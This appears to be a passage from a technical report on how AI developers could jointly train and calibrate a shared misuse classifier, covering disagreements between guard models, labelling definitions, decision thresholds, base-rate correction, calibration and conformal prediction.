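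The three guard models flag different kinds of content. On sentences that simpler filters had let through, 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the representation of social groups. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that look up documents, Google's ShieldGemma was the outlier instead. Llama Guard reached a kappa of 0.66 with another guard model, WildGuard, while ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two. These three models flagged similar shares of the replies, between 14% and 20%, but differed in which kinds of harm they flagged most. Developers that compared only their total flag rates would miss such differences.

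A single category can cause most of a disagreement between systems. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, tested three systems on 258 counselling transcripts. ShieldGemma flagged 1% of the material, OpenAI's moderation endpoint 2% and Llama Guard 28%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell into its specialised advice category, which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Without that category, its rate would be about 3%. Each system's results varied little across five runs on every transcript, so random variation between runs explains very little of the gap.

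The datasets that researchers use to test guard models also follow different policies. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team that built Qwen3Guard, gave the model a third label, "controversial", for cases whose status depends on the policy. When the team counted controversial prompts as unsafe, the largest version of the model had an F1 score of 91.4% on a dataset called Aegis and 68.8% on one from OpenAI. When the team counted them as safe, the scores were 76.0% on Aegis and 81.3% on the OpenAI dataset.

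Qwen found that dataset makers' policies differ more for prompts than for replies. It suggests that some allow borderline prompts because the chatbot may still answer safely, while others want to stop them before the chatbot answers. If developers differ in the same way, they would find it easier to agree on a shared classifier for replies than on one for prompts.

Public guard models are only a stand-in for developers' internal labels. A guard model's output reflects the model's errors as well as its developer's definitions, and much of the text in these tests was not chatbot misuse. Developers' reviewers may agree more about obvious malware and less about dual-use requests.

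*CourtGuard* (2026) describes checking samples from several safety benchmarks against a single policy. Some labels flipped, often because the original dataset defined harm differently or labelled only the prompt and not the whole exchange, rather than because the original label was wrong. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked four language models to state their policy on copyright infringement and got four types of rule. Two of the models, from DeepSeek and Meta, stated rules with conditions but scored only 0.07 and 0.08 for consistency with them. Developers would therefore have to compare the labels they assign as well as their written policies.

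### What the shared classifier learns

Let hₖ(x) be the probability that developer k labels prompt x as misuse, and let s be the shared classifier's score for that prompt. Classifiers usually train on the log loss, which is −log s if the label is misuse and −log(1 − s) if it is harmless. Developer k's influence at x is pₖPₖ(x), its weight in the average times how often such a prompt occurs in its logs. The expected loss at x is therefore

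−Σ pₖPₖ(x) · [hₖ(x) log s + (1 − hₖ(x)) log(1 − s)]

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best score:

s(x) = Σ pₖPₖ(x)hₖ(x) / Σ pₖPₖ(x)

Here, s(x) is a weighted average of the developers' label probabilities. If each developer's weight is proportional to the size of its log, s(x) is the share of all logged copies of the prompt that are labeled as misuse. Real prompts rarely repeat word for word, so in practice x stands for a group of prompts that the classifier can't tell apart.

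Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A user asks for code that exploits a known flaw in a company's server and gives no proof of permission. A gives such prompts the misuse label with probability 0.95. B and C, which have many customers in security testing, do so with probability 0.05. If all three see these prompts equally often, the shared score is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.50

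If one developer misses the whole training run, the others' weights are rescaled to add to 1. The table also gives the scores when B sees such prompts ten times as often as A and C do.

| Who trains | All see the prompt equally often | B sees it ten times as often |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Without A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Without B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Without C | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Suppose all three developers block prompts that score above 0.60. When all three take part in training, they all allow the prompt, even A, which wanted to block it. If C misses the run, the score rises to 0.61, and C blocks a request from its own customers that it considers harmless. The score also rises if C misses only some rounds, unless the coordinator corrects the weights for attendance.

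*A survey on Clustered Federated Learning* (2025) defines this form of concept shift for clients with the same input distribution. Developers' inputs differ too, which makes the problem worse. In the right-hand column, B's definition dominates because B receives more of the disputed prompts, although its agreed weight is still 0.3. A developer with permissive rules may well attract more borderline requests and so gain influence over how the shared classifier scores them.

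*Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (2012) uses the same kind of weighted average to combine predictors trained on different sources. In that paper, all sources share one correct answer, so it makes sense to rely on the predictor that has seen the most inputs of the relevant kind. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) likewise starts its analysis of the log loss by assuming that every source has the same label probabilities. If developers disagree about the correct answer, B's definition isn't better just because B has seen more of the prompts.

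The average also doesn't show whether reviewers disagree within each developer or between developers. A score of 0.50 could mean that reviewers at all three developers are split on a prompt, or that A is almost certain it is misuse while B and C are almost certain it is harmless. A would want to send the first prompt to a human reviewer and block the second, but no decision threshold can separate two prompts with the same score.

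### Why better training does not help

A drift correction such as SCAFFOLD would only move the classifier's score closer to 0.50, the optimum of the joint objective. At this prompt, each developer could reach an expected log loss of 0.20 with its own classifier. The best shared score gives a loss of 0.69, which is no better than chance. The difference of 0.49 is the prompt's contribution to Γ, the average extra loss from sharing one model. More rounds of training would not remove it.

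Changing the training settings can move the score without resolving the conflict. Suppose the classifier has one free parameter for this prompt. If each round has very many local steps, each developer's copy reaches that developer's label probability, h, and FedAvg averages the log-odds, log(h/(1 − h)). When B does not take part, the shared score is 0.78, whereas the joint objective would give 0.69. When all three take part and B sees the prompt ten times as often, the score is 0.50, whereas the objective would give 0.17. Each of these numbers is still a compromise between 0.05 and 0.95.

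*Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (Brännvall, 2026) tested federated averaging (FedAvg) on clients with conflicting labels. The task was classifying handwritten digits, but each group of clients used its own random permutation of the ten labels, so an image of a 3 might be labeled 7 in one group and 1 in another. FedAvg reached 49.5% accuracy with two groups and 33.2% with three, while separate models for each group reached about 99%.

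These FedAvg results are close to the best that any single model could do. When two equally large groups never agree on a label, a model can be right for only one of them on each example, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. With three such groups, the limit is a third.

Another of Brännvall's tests gave a similar result with a milder conflict. One group sorted the digits into odd and even, and the other into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). If even and low share a label, the two rules agree on 0, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so a single model can reach at most 80% accuracy. FedAvg reached 79.3%. The average doesn't show that the errors can all fall on the other four digits, where any answer is wrong for one group. A misuse classifier could likewise do well overall and still fail on most of the dual-use prompts that developers disagree about.

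More data did not raise FedAvg above the 50% limit either. In the permuted-label test with two groups, it scored 39.9% with about 300 images per client and 49.4% with about 6,000. A larger model might distinguish prompts that a small one confuses, but it can't give the same prompt two different scores unless it is also given the developer's identity.

### Reviewers' mistakes and differences of policy

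Labels also conflict because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose all three developers agree that the exploit request is misuse, but their reviewers mislabel 10% of such prompts at random. Each developer then labels the request as misuse with probability 0.90, and the shared classifier's score is also 0.90, whichever developers take part. If the developers' error rates range from 5% to 20%, the score stays between 0.80 and 0.95. Random mistakes therefore make the classifier less confident, whereas a policy difference can move a prompt's score from almost certainly harmless to probable misuse when one developer joins.

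*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which calls for better instructions and quality control. The policy may be ambiguous and need clarifying. Or annotators may hold different values, and the people in charge must decide how to take those into account. The last two causes overlap, since clarifying an ambiguous policy often means choosing between values.

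The examples come from 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Raters were supposed to assess only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without contradicting the user, a case the policy did not clearly address.

The first group consistently misunderstood the task. If all of one developer's reviewers made this mistake, it would affect the shared classifier in the same way as a different policy, and the score would again depend on whether that developer took part. More data would not average the mistake out, but correcting the instructions and then relabelling would remove it.

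Developers could estimate how much of their disagreement is random by having two reviewers at each company label the same invented prompts. Suppose reviewers from different companies disagree on 12% of the prompts. If reviewers within a company disagree on 10%, most of the disagreement between companies is noise or an unclear rule, but if they disagree on only 2%, the companies probably follow different policies. The invented prompts should include many borderline cases, since easy ones would lower both rates.

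Labels can still differ when developers use AI models to label their logs. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, without giving them detailed guidelines. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies, including pairs from the same company. If each developer labels its logs with its own model, some of these differences will end up in the shared classifier.

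Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each annotator's labels to find out why labels differ. The model predicts the label from which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in the text. They tested the method on two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. Comparing the two fitted models revealed the difference in instructions. The fitted models matched between 71% and 91% of the labels on new text, so they describe an annotator's policy only roughly. Developers could use them to find the topics on which their labels differ most, and then discuss actual examples.

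A developer must label some prompts before the group can make such a comparison and tell whether the shared classifier suits it. A new member's traffic can show that its users ask about software flaws, but not which of those requests the developer would block. *FLUX* (2025), which presents a method for grouping similar clients, leaves out tests on new clients that label the same input differently, a form of concept shift, because the problem is unsolvable without their labels.

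### Agreeing on one written definition

The obvious remedy is for all developers to relabel their logs using one definition. Berlin and Swanda (2026) of Cisco tested how precise that definition would have to be in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They wrote a "constitution" for each category, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. They then had six language models label real ChatGPT conversations, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution.

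The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which a model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether the user intended harm. In each cell, the first number is for the paragraph and the second for the constitution.

| Model | Harassment | Non-violent crime | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 → 0.7 | 6.2 → 1.4 | 1.5 → 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 → 1.0 | 10.1 → 1.6 | 2.7 → 0.4 |
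| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 → 0.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.2 |

The largest reduction was 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. Most of the improvement came from explicit exclusions, such as fiction with no real target, insults aimed at the AI, and dual-use security questions. This is good evidence that detailed definitions help, and suggests that developers could label their logs with different strong models and still get similar results.

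The remaining disagreements matter more than the raw numbers suggest, because harassment is rare. Cisco's system flags it in about 8.8 of every 1,000 conversations. With the short definition, GPT-5.4 and Opus disagreed on almost three times that many. With the constitution, they disagreed on 1.0 per 1,000, or about one for every nine flagged conversations.

Human reviewers had more trouble than language models with the long documents. Berlin and Swanda gave both the same constitutions and 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On non-violent crime, three human annotators disagreed on 118 conversations and three language models on 33. The document explicitly covers piracy, but for about 100 requests, such as how to download a copyrighted film for free, only one annotator in four marked the request as a crime. The others apparently relied on their own view of piracy.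 Developers who want a common definition may therefore have to replace human labelling with AI, and use people mainly to write the rules and settle disputes.

Even the three strongest models still had 191 disagreements on the ChatGPT conversations, counting separately whether the user intended harm and whether harmful material appeared. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous, with the models citing different provisions of the same document. The largest groups were role-play involving real people, slurs in educational contexts, and abuse by the chatbot towards the user.

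Much of the ambiguity was about how suspicious to be of the user. Each constitution specifies how cautious to be about flagging, but two models can apply the same "high" setting differently. Developers also differ in how suspicious they are of users, so a company that accepts many false alarms to stop attacks and one that serves professional security testers could apply the same rules and still label the exploit request differently.

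The study is also an easier test than an agreement between rivals would be, because one company wrote the constitutions. It had refined them, using other conversations, by repeatedly looking for disagreements between language models and adding rules to settle them. Rivals would first have to agree on those rules. The first version of the harassment document excluded political criticism, so requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians did not count as harassment, although the human annotators thought they should. Berlin and Swanda revised the document to bring it closer to the annotators' view, a change that competitors might argue over for months.

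*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found similar limits with real platform rules. The study gave several models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky, in more or less detail. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. But two models with the full policy still disagreed on some posts, for example about which label adult content should get or whether a post was rude or acceptable, and when they disagreed they tended to cite different rules. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, people considered 27 unsafe. The reported precision and recall imply that Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 and GPT-5.6 about 50.

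Specialised guard models may be unable to follow a common definition. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, even when given the full policy, did worse than the general-purpose model it is based on. When Kim and colleagues gave moderation systems one another's category definitions, their results did not become more comparable, partly because OpenAI's endpoint has fixed categories. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can find every rule a conversation violates. Guard models that accept a custom policy did reasonably well on its simplest level but very badly when rules depended on one another or came from an unfamiliar framework. Developers should therefore apply the definition with a strong general-purpose model and train the shared classifier on the resulting labels.

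Developers can more easily accept a common definition if it describes what happened and leaves the response to each of them. Berlin and Swanda record separately whether the user intended harm and whether harmful material appeared in the conversation, so a company can act on either or both. For the exploit request, the label could be "asks for working exploit code without proof of permission". If A, B and C each assigned it with probability 0.95, the shared score would be 0.95 whichever of them took part. A could then block such requests, while B and C allowed them for customers they had checked. This works less well when developers disagree about intent, because reviewers have to infer it.

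Whenever the definition changes, developers have to relabel their logs, and a developer that has deleted its old conversations can apply the new definition only to new ones. Suppose A, B and C all agree that the exploit request should now count as misuse, but only A has relabelled its logs. The label probabilities are again 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, and the shared score is 0.50 despite the agreement. To avoid this, each developer should record which version of the definition its labels follow, and the coordinator should switch to the new version only when everyone has finished relabelling.

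## Decision thresholds, base rates and calibration

Developers that agree on how likely a prompt is to be misuse may still want to treat it differently. One can block at a score of 0.50 and another at 0.80 without affecting the shared classifier, as long as they apply these thresholds only to its output. If they also use the thresholds to label logged conversations for training, the difference in strictness becomes concept shift, because similar conversations can get different labels at different developers.

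### Strictness in the labels and in the decisions

Suppose developers A and B each show the same request to ten reviewers, and at both companies six of the ten call it misuse. A labels a request as misuse when at least half the reviewers do, and B only when at least 80% do, so A's label is 1 and B's is 0. With equal weights, the shared classifier's score for this request settles at 0.50, even though the reviewers' votes split the same way at both companies. The score moves towards 1 if B leaves and towards 0 if A leaves.

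Log loss also works with fractional labels, so both developers can train on the share itself, 0.6. If they do, the score settles at 0.60 whoever takes part. A can then block the request with a threshold of 0.50, and B can allow it with a threshold of 0.80.

In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained Polish safety classifiers to predict the share of annotators who judged a text harmful. They used 6,885 texts with an average of seven or eight ratings each, and let the classifiers' users choose the threshold. For testing, they needed yes-or-no labels, so they counted a text as harmful if 60% of the annotators agreed, and flagged it if the model's score exceeded 0.5. A correct prediction of 55% would therefore count as a false alarm.

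If a developer labels only the conversations it has flagged, a threshold applied after training still affects later training, because a lower threshold brings more borderline examples into the next training set. The developer should therefore also label a random sample of the conversations it let through.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

A score p is calibrated if a fraction p of the conversations with that score really are misuse. Let c_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless conversation and c_FN the cost of letting misuse through. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, and allowing has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Blocking is at least as cheap when

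(1 − p) · c_FP ≤ p · c_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose developer A runs a public chatbot and considers a missed fraud nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked user. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Developer B sells to security testers, who cancel their contracts if B keeps blocking them, so it considers a wrong block four times as bad as a miss. Its threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. If a conversation scores 0.50, A is right to block it and B is right to allow it, so the group has no reason to agree on a threshold.

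Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs, and c_FP and c_FN are the extra costs of a wrong decision over a right one. The general version matters if a person has to read every flagged conversation, because correct flags also take time to review.

The harm from each kind of error also differs between categories. If missing a request about biological weapons is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is about 0.0001. The classifier's scores must then be accurate for very small probabilities, which is hard to check.

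Existing guard models are often poorly calibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups items by score, takes the gap between the average score and the actual frequency in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes the model's scores as calibrated to reflect likelihood. When developers label prompts differently, a shared classifier's scores can be calibrated on the developers' combined data but miscalibrated for each developer.

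### Correcting for how common misuse is

Even without such disagreements, a score is calibrated only for a particular base rate, the share b of misuse in the traffic. By Bayes' rule, the odds that conversation x is misuse are

P(misuse | x) / P(harmless | x) = [P(x | misuse) / P(x | harmless)] · [b / (1 − b)]

Under pure label shift, the first factor is the same at every developer, and only the base rate differs. A developer with base rate b′ can convert the shared score p into its own score p′:

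p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] · [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

Suppose misuse made up 1% of the training data but makes up only 0.1% of a developer's traffic. A score of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1. Multiplying by the odds of misuse in the traffic divided by the odds in the training data (0.00100/0.0101) gives odds of 0.099, so the corrected score is about 0.09. The developer can instead leave the scores unchanged and raise its threshold. To block only conversations with a corrected score above 0.50, it needs a threshold of 0.91 on the shared score.

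The correction also protects a developer from changes in who takes part. Suppose the 1% is the average of three equally weighted developers with base rates of 2.8%, 0.1% and 0.1%. If the first one leaves, the training base rate drops to 0.1%, and the retrained classifier gives the same conversation a score of 0.09 instead of 0.50. A remaining developer with a fixed threshold of 0.50 on the shared score would stop blocking it. With the correction, that developer's score for the conversation is 0.09 both before and after the departure. The coordinator should therefore publish the training base rate with every release, which it can calculate from summed counts without seeing any one developer's counts.

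Elkan explicitly assumes that only the base rate changes and that the distribution of examples within each class stays the same. This is often doubtful for misuse logs. Suppose a conversation asks for exploit code, and such requests are five times as common in the harmless traffic of a developer with many security testers as in the harmless training data. The odds of misuse then fall by another factor of five, which lowers the correct score from 0.09 to 0.02.

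The developer also has to estimate its own base rate. If it labels 10,000 random conversations and finds ten cases of misuse, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%, and the corrected score from 0.05 to 0.15.

The base rate in training also depends on how developers select their examples. Many will leave out most harmless conversations because misuse is rare. If half the training data is misuse, a score of 0.90 corresponds to a probability of misuse below 1% for a developer with a base rate of 0.1%. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen team found that raising the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from 1:1 to 2:1 made its guard model more permissive, so that it reclassified some borderline items as safe.

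Elkan's theory predicts such a shift. Multiplying the number of harmless training examples by t/(1 − t) while keeping a threshold of 0.5 has the same effect as moving the threshold to t. Doubling them is equivalent to raising the threshold to 0.67. A company that trains alone can use either method. In a federation, a developer that changes its mix of examples to make its own decisions stricter also raises everyone else's scores, so it should change its threshold instead.

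### How many conversations get flagged

Low base rates also cause many false alarms. Suppose a developer has 10 million conversations a day, of which 0.01%, or 1,000, are misuse. Its classifier flags 80% of the misuse (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless conversations (its false-positive rate). It produces 800 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 7%. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, reviewing them all takes 360 hours a day, or 45 people working eight-hour shifts.

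With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision varies widely between developers:

| Share of misuse | True flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | about 10,000 | 44% |
| 1% | 80,000 | 9,900 | 89% |

The first developer may decide that it can only afford to count flags against an account, while the third can block on every flag.

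A higher threshold reduces false flags but usually misses more misuse. Some classifiers barely allow this trade-off. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were nearly zero or one. With its false-positive rate capped at 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Even a 1% rate would mean 100,000 false flags a day in the example. A guard that gave a label without reasoning had much smoother scores, which leave room to move the threshold.

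### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Each training round can shift the scores of all conversations, even if the classifier ranks them in the same order as before. Suppose the log-odds of harmless conversations follow a normal distribution with mean −6 and standard deviation 2. A threshold of 0.545 then gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the next release adds 0.5 to every log-odds value, the same threshold gives 0.23%, and false flags rise from 10,000 to almost 23,000 a day among 10 million harmless conversations. A rise in the training base rate from 1% to 1.6% would be enough to cause this shift. Measures of ranking quality would not change, and raising the threshold to 0.664 would restore every earlier decision.

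*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) measured the problem for models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold across six models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered F1 by 28 points. Successive releases of one shared classifier would probably differ less than these six models did.

Changing the threshold alone can also have a large effect. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the difference between two versions of their smaller classifier entirely to a corrected threshold for crime. Precision on 3,000 user prompts rose from 67% to 78%, while recall on a separate set of almost entirely crime-related prompts fell from 70% to 56%.

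### Keeping decisions steady

The simplest protection is to stay on one release. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, and its *Moderation* guide warns that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. Its *Moderations* reference lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, beside the one that always points to the latest model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives test results from the release date, which do not cover more recent datasets. A developer that stays on one release still has to switch eventually to keep up with new attacks.

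Before switching, a developer can recalibrate the new scores on its own labelled conversations. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all log-odds by a single number, the temperature. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, this cut the calibration error of the guard without reasoning from 4.3% to 1.5%. But temperature scaling can't correct for a changed base rate. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.50 at any temperature. To correct for the base rate, the developer must also add a constant (−2.31 in the earlier example) to the log-odds.

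Recalibration requires enough labelled data, as *Distribution-Level AirComp for Wireless Federated Learning under Data Scarcity and Heterogeneity* (2025) notes for small devices. Large developers have the same problem when misuse is rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains only about ten cases of misuse.

A developer can avoid most of this labelling by choosing its threshold from the false-positive rate. It runs the new classifier on its own harmless traffic and picks the score that only 0.1% of these conversations exceed. If misuse makes up 0.01% of traffic, it can use unlabelled conversations instead, because flagging the top 0.1% of all traffic gives a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. This shortcut fails when misuse makes up 1% of traffic, because most of the top 0.1% may be real misuse.

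*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) calibrates the whole range of scores, so that a given score corresponds to the same false-positive rate in every release. On one held-out split, the relative error in that rate was at most 2.3% for rates between 10% and 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. Estimating very low rates takes many examples. Only about ten of 10,000 harmless conversations exceed a threshold set for 0.1%, so the actual rate could easily be a third higher or lower. With a million conversations, the error is about 3%.

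The harmless sample also has to resemble future traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a jailbreak detector calibrated on curated prompts may have a very different false-positive rate on real users' conversations. The invented prompts that developers can share freely are therefore a poor basis for setting thresholds. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a text-similarity detector for AI agents raised no false alarms on 192 calibration replies from either of two models. On new legitimate tasks, the detector flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's at the same thresholds. Both the wording of the requests and the format of the sources had changed, so either may have caused the increase.

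Two releases of the classifier can have the same false-positive rate and still flag different conversations. Each may flag 10,000 harmless conversations a day, with only 8,000 in common. The new release then blocks 2,000 harmless conversations that the old one allowed, and allows 2,000 that the old one blocked. A regression test on a fixed set of conversations would reveal this. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen decisions changes, the true share of changes is probably below 0.1%. At 10 million decisions a day, that could still be almost 10,000 changes, so the set should be larger and include extra conversations with scores near the threshold. It also needs new examples from time to time, because results on old attacks are weak evidence of how the releases differ on new ones.

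### Calibrating the shared classifier together

Developers with too few labelled cases to calibrate the classifier alone can calibrate it jointly, just as they train it, without exchanging conversations. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025) tests two main approaches to this on classifiers trained with FedAvg.

In binning, each client divides the range of scores into intervals and counts the items in each interval that do and don't belong to the category. The coordinator adds up the counts and replaces each score with the share of items in its interval that belong to the category. In temperature scaling, each client fits its own temperature and the coordinator averages them. Maddock and colleagues also tested both methods with differential privacy, which limits what the result reveals about any one client by clipping contributions and adding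 noise.

The table shows calibration errors in per cent, averaged over the classes, after 12 calibration rounds. For the first two datasets, the classes were split very unevenly among 100 clients. The binning method is a weighted version that relies more on the original score when it has few examples of a class.

| Data | Before | Binning | Temperature | Binning, private | Temperature, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
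| CIFAR-10 photographs | 8.11 | 2.50 | 2.43 | 3.09 | 4.42 |
| House numbers | 2.05 | 1.48 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.01 |
| Handwritten characters | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Next letter in Shakespeare | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Calibration helped a lot when the original error was large. On Shakespeare, the only text dataset, the original error was small and no method improved it noticeably. Unweighted binning sometimes lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Maddock and colleagues recommend temperature scaling when differential privacy is used, and weighted binning over about 30 rounds otherwise.

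Changing the training method may also improve calibration. *FedEMA-Distill* (2026), in which clients share predictions instead of parameters, reports a calibration error of about 0.06, compared with 0.10 for FedAvg.

Joint calibration adjusts scores to match the misuse rate in the developers' pooled data. Suppose developers A and B have the same number of conversations with a score of 0.50, of which 90% are misuse at A and 10% at B. The pooled rate is 50%, so joint calibration leaves the score at 0.50, which is too low for A and too high for B. Each developer would still need to correct the scores for its own traffic.

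A low average error can also hide large errors near the threshold. In the review-load example, about 0.1% of conversations are flagged. If their average score is 0.90 but only 7% are misuse, the scores are too high by 0.83 on average. These conversations still add less than 0.1 percentage points to the ECE because they are so few, and the rest add little because nearly all are harmless and score close to zero. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) therefore also measures the largest error in any score range. Developers could simply calculate the calibration error of flagged conversations separately.

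### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single score. To aim for sets that contain the correct label 95% of the time, a developer measures the classifier's error on each calibration example, for instance as one minus the score it gave the correct label. The developer then finds the value that about 95% of these errors don't exceed. For a new conversation, the set contains every label whose error would be no larger than this value. The developer could block the conversation when the set contains only misuse, and send it to a reviewer when the set contains both misuse and harmless.

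The prediction set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time if calibration and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Differences between developers' logs break this assumption. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* that label shift alone breaks it. When they tested methods for predicting molecular properties, all of them lost some coverage under stronger shift. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the estimated class proportions by making the coverage guarantee hold across a range of plausible values.

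In *Conformalized Neural Networks for Federated Uncertainty Quantification under Dual Heterogeneity* (Nguyen, Wang and Ku, 2026), six clients each used their own calibration data to calculate a cut-off for which labels to include in a prediction set. The coordinator averaged the cut-offs, giving more weight to clients with more examples. With a target of 95%, the sets contained the correct label for 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.8% of handwritten digits. An earlier method that corrects for label shift reached only 40% on the digits. However, the CIFAR-10 sets contained 5.8 of the ten classes on average, and all clients shared the same training and test data, unlike AI developers. Averaging cut-offs also doesn't guarantee the target coverage with a limited number of examples. Nguyen and colleagues note that average coverage of 95% can hide a client with only 90% if another has 100%.

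*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims for the target coverage at each client. When calibrating for one client, it gives more weight to other clients' examples if similar inputs are common at that client. With 11 clients, 100 calibration examples each and a target of 90%, average coverage was between 90.3% and 92.0% on nine datasets. Coverage for a method without these weights fell to 84.2% on one of them. In the only classification task, recognising images in ten classes, the prediction sets contained nine classes on average, which is almost useless for a decision. The method also handles only covariate shift, so it would not help developers that label the same prompt differently.

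Overall coverage means little when misuse is rare. At a base rate of 0.01%, a classifier that labels every conversation harmless is right 99.99% of the time. Developers would need a separate guarantee for the misuse class. A 95% target requires at least 19 labelled misuse cases, and finding that many at this base rate would take about 190,000 randomly sampled conversations. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if traffic can shift in any way, no method can reliably find such class-specific cut-offs without labels from the new traffic.

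### Why precision and recall are hard to compare

Differences in base rates and in reference labels both make precision differ between developers that use the same classifier. Suppose developers A and B check the same 1,000 flagged conversations, of which 300 are clear misuse, 400 are dual-use requests and 300 are harmless. If A counts the dual-use requests as misuse and B doesn't, A reports a precision of 70% and B reports 30%. Their recall differs as well, because they count different totals of misuse.

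Wróbel and colleagues compared several guard models on 3,000 prompts from Polish users, judging each model by its own categories. The researchers' own smaller classifier flagged 85 prompts, and annotators agreed with 66 of them (78% precision). A small Qwen3Guard model flagged 581, and annotators also agreed with 66 (11% precision). Qwen3Guard would therefore bother many more users, but the results don't show which model misses more misuse, because the two groups of 66 follow different definitions and the annotators didn't check prompts that no model had flagged.

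Recall will be hard to measure even with a common definition. In the review-load example, the classifier misses 200 cases among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 50,000 would contain about one of them. Developers can find more of these cases by checking more of the conversations that score just below the threshold, but they then need to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate recall.

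Thresholds are another source of differences. In *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of moderation systems, Chance and Chang (2026) used a cut-off of 0.5 for ShieldGemma and 0.7 for Google's Perspective API, and noted that OpenAI's decision boundary isn't visible. The choice of cut-off can change which system looks strictest.

For a fair comparison, developers could label a common test set using one definition of misuse and report recall at the same false-positive rate, for example 0.1%. Each could then calculate its expected precision at its own base rate. This estimate would hold for a developer's real traffic only if its misuse and harmless conversations resemble those in the test set.

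## Sharing part of the model and keeping the rest private

If developers share one score, each can choose its own threshold, but that only makes a developer stricter or more lenient overall. Developers need separate scores if one is to treat exploit requests as worse than defamation while another does the opposite. Several designs give each developer its own score and still let developers learn from each other's logs.

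| Design | What developers exchange | What stays private | Disagreements it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, private heads | Encoder updates | Head and category list | Any that the encoder can tell apart |
| Personal model tied to a shared one | Updates to the shared model | A second, complete model | Any, to a degree that one parameter sets |
| Clusters | Updates to one model per cluster | Only the logs | Between clusters, not within them |
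| Model conditioned on data statistics | Updates to the shared model | The statistics | Those that affect the statistics |
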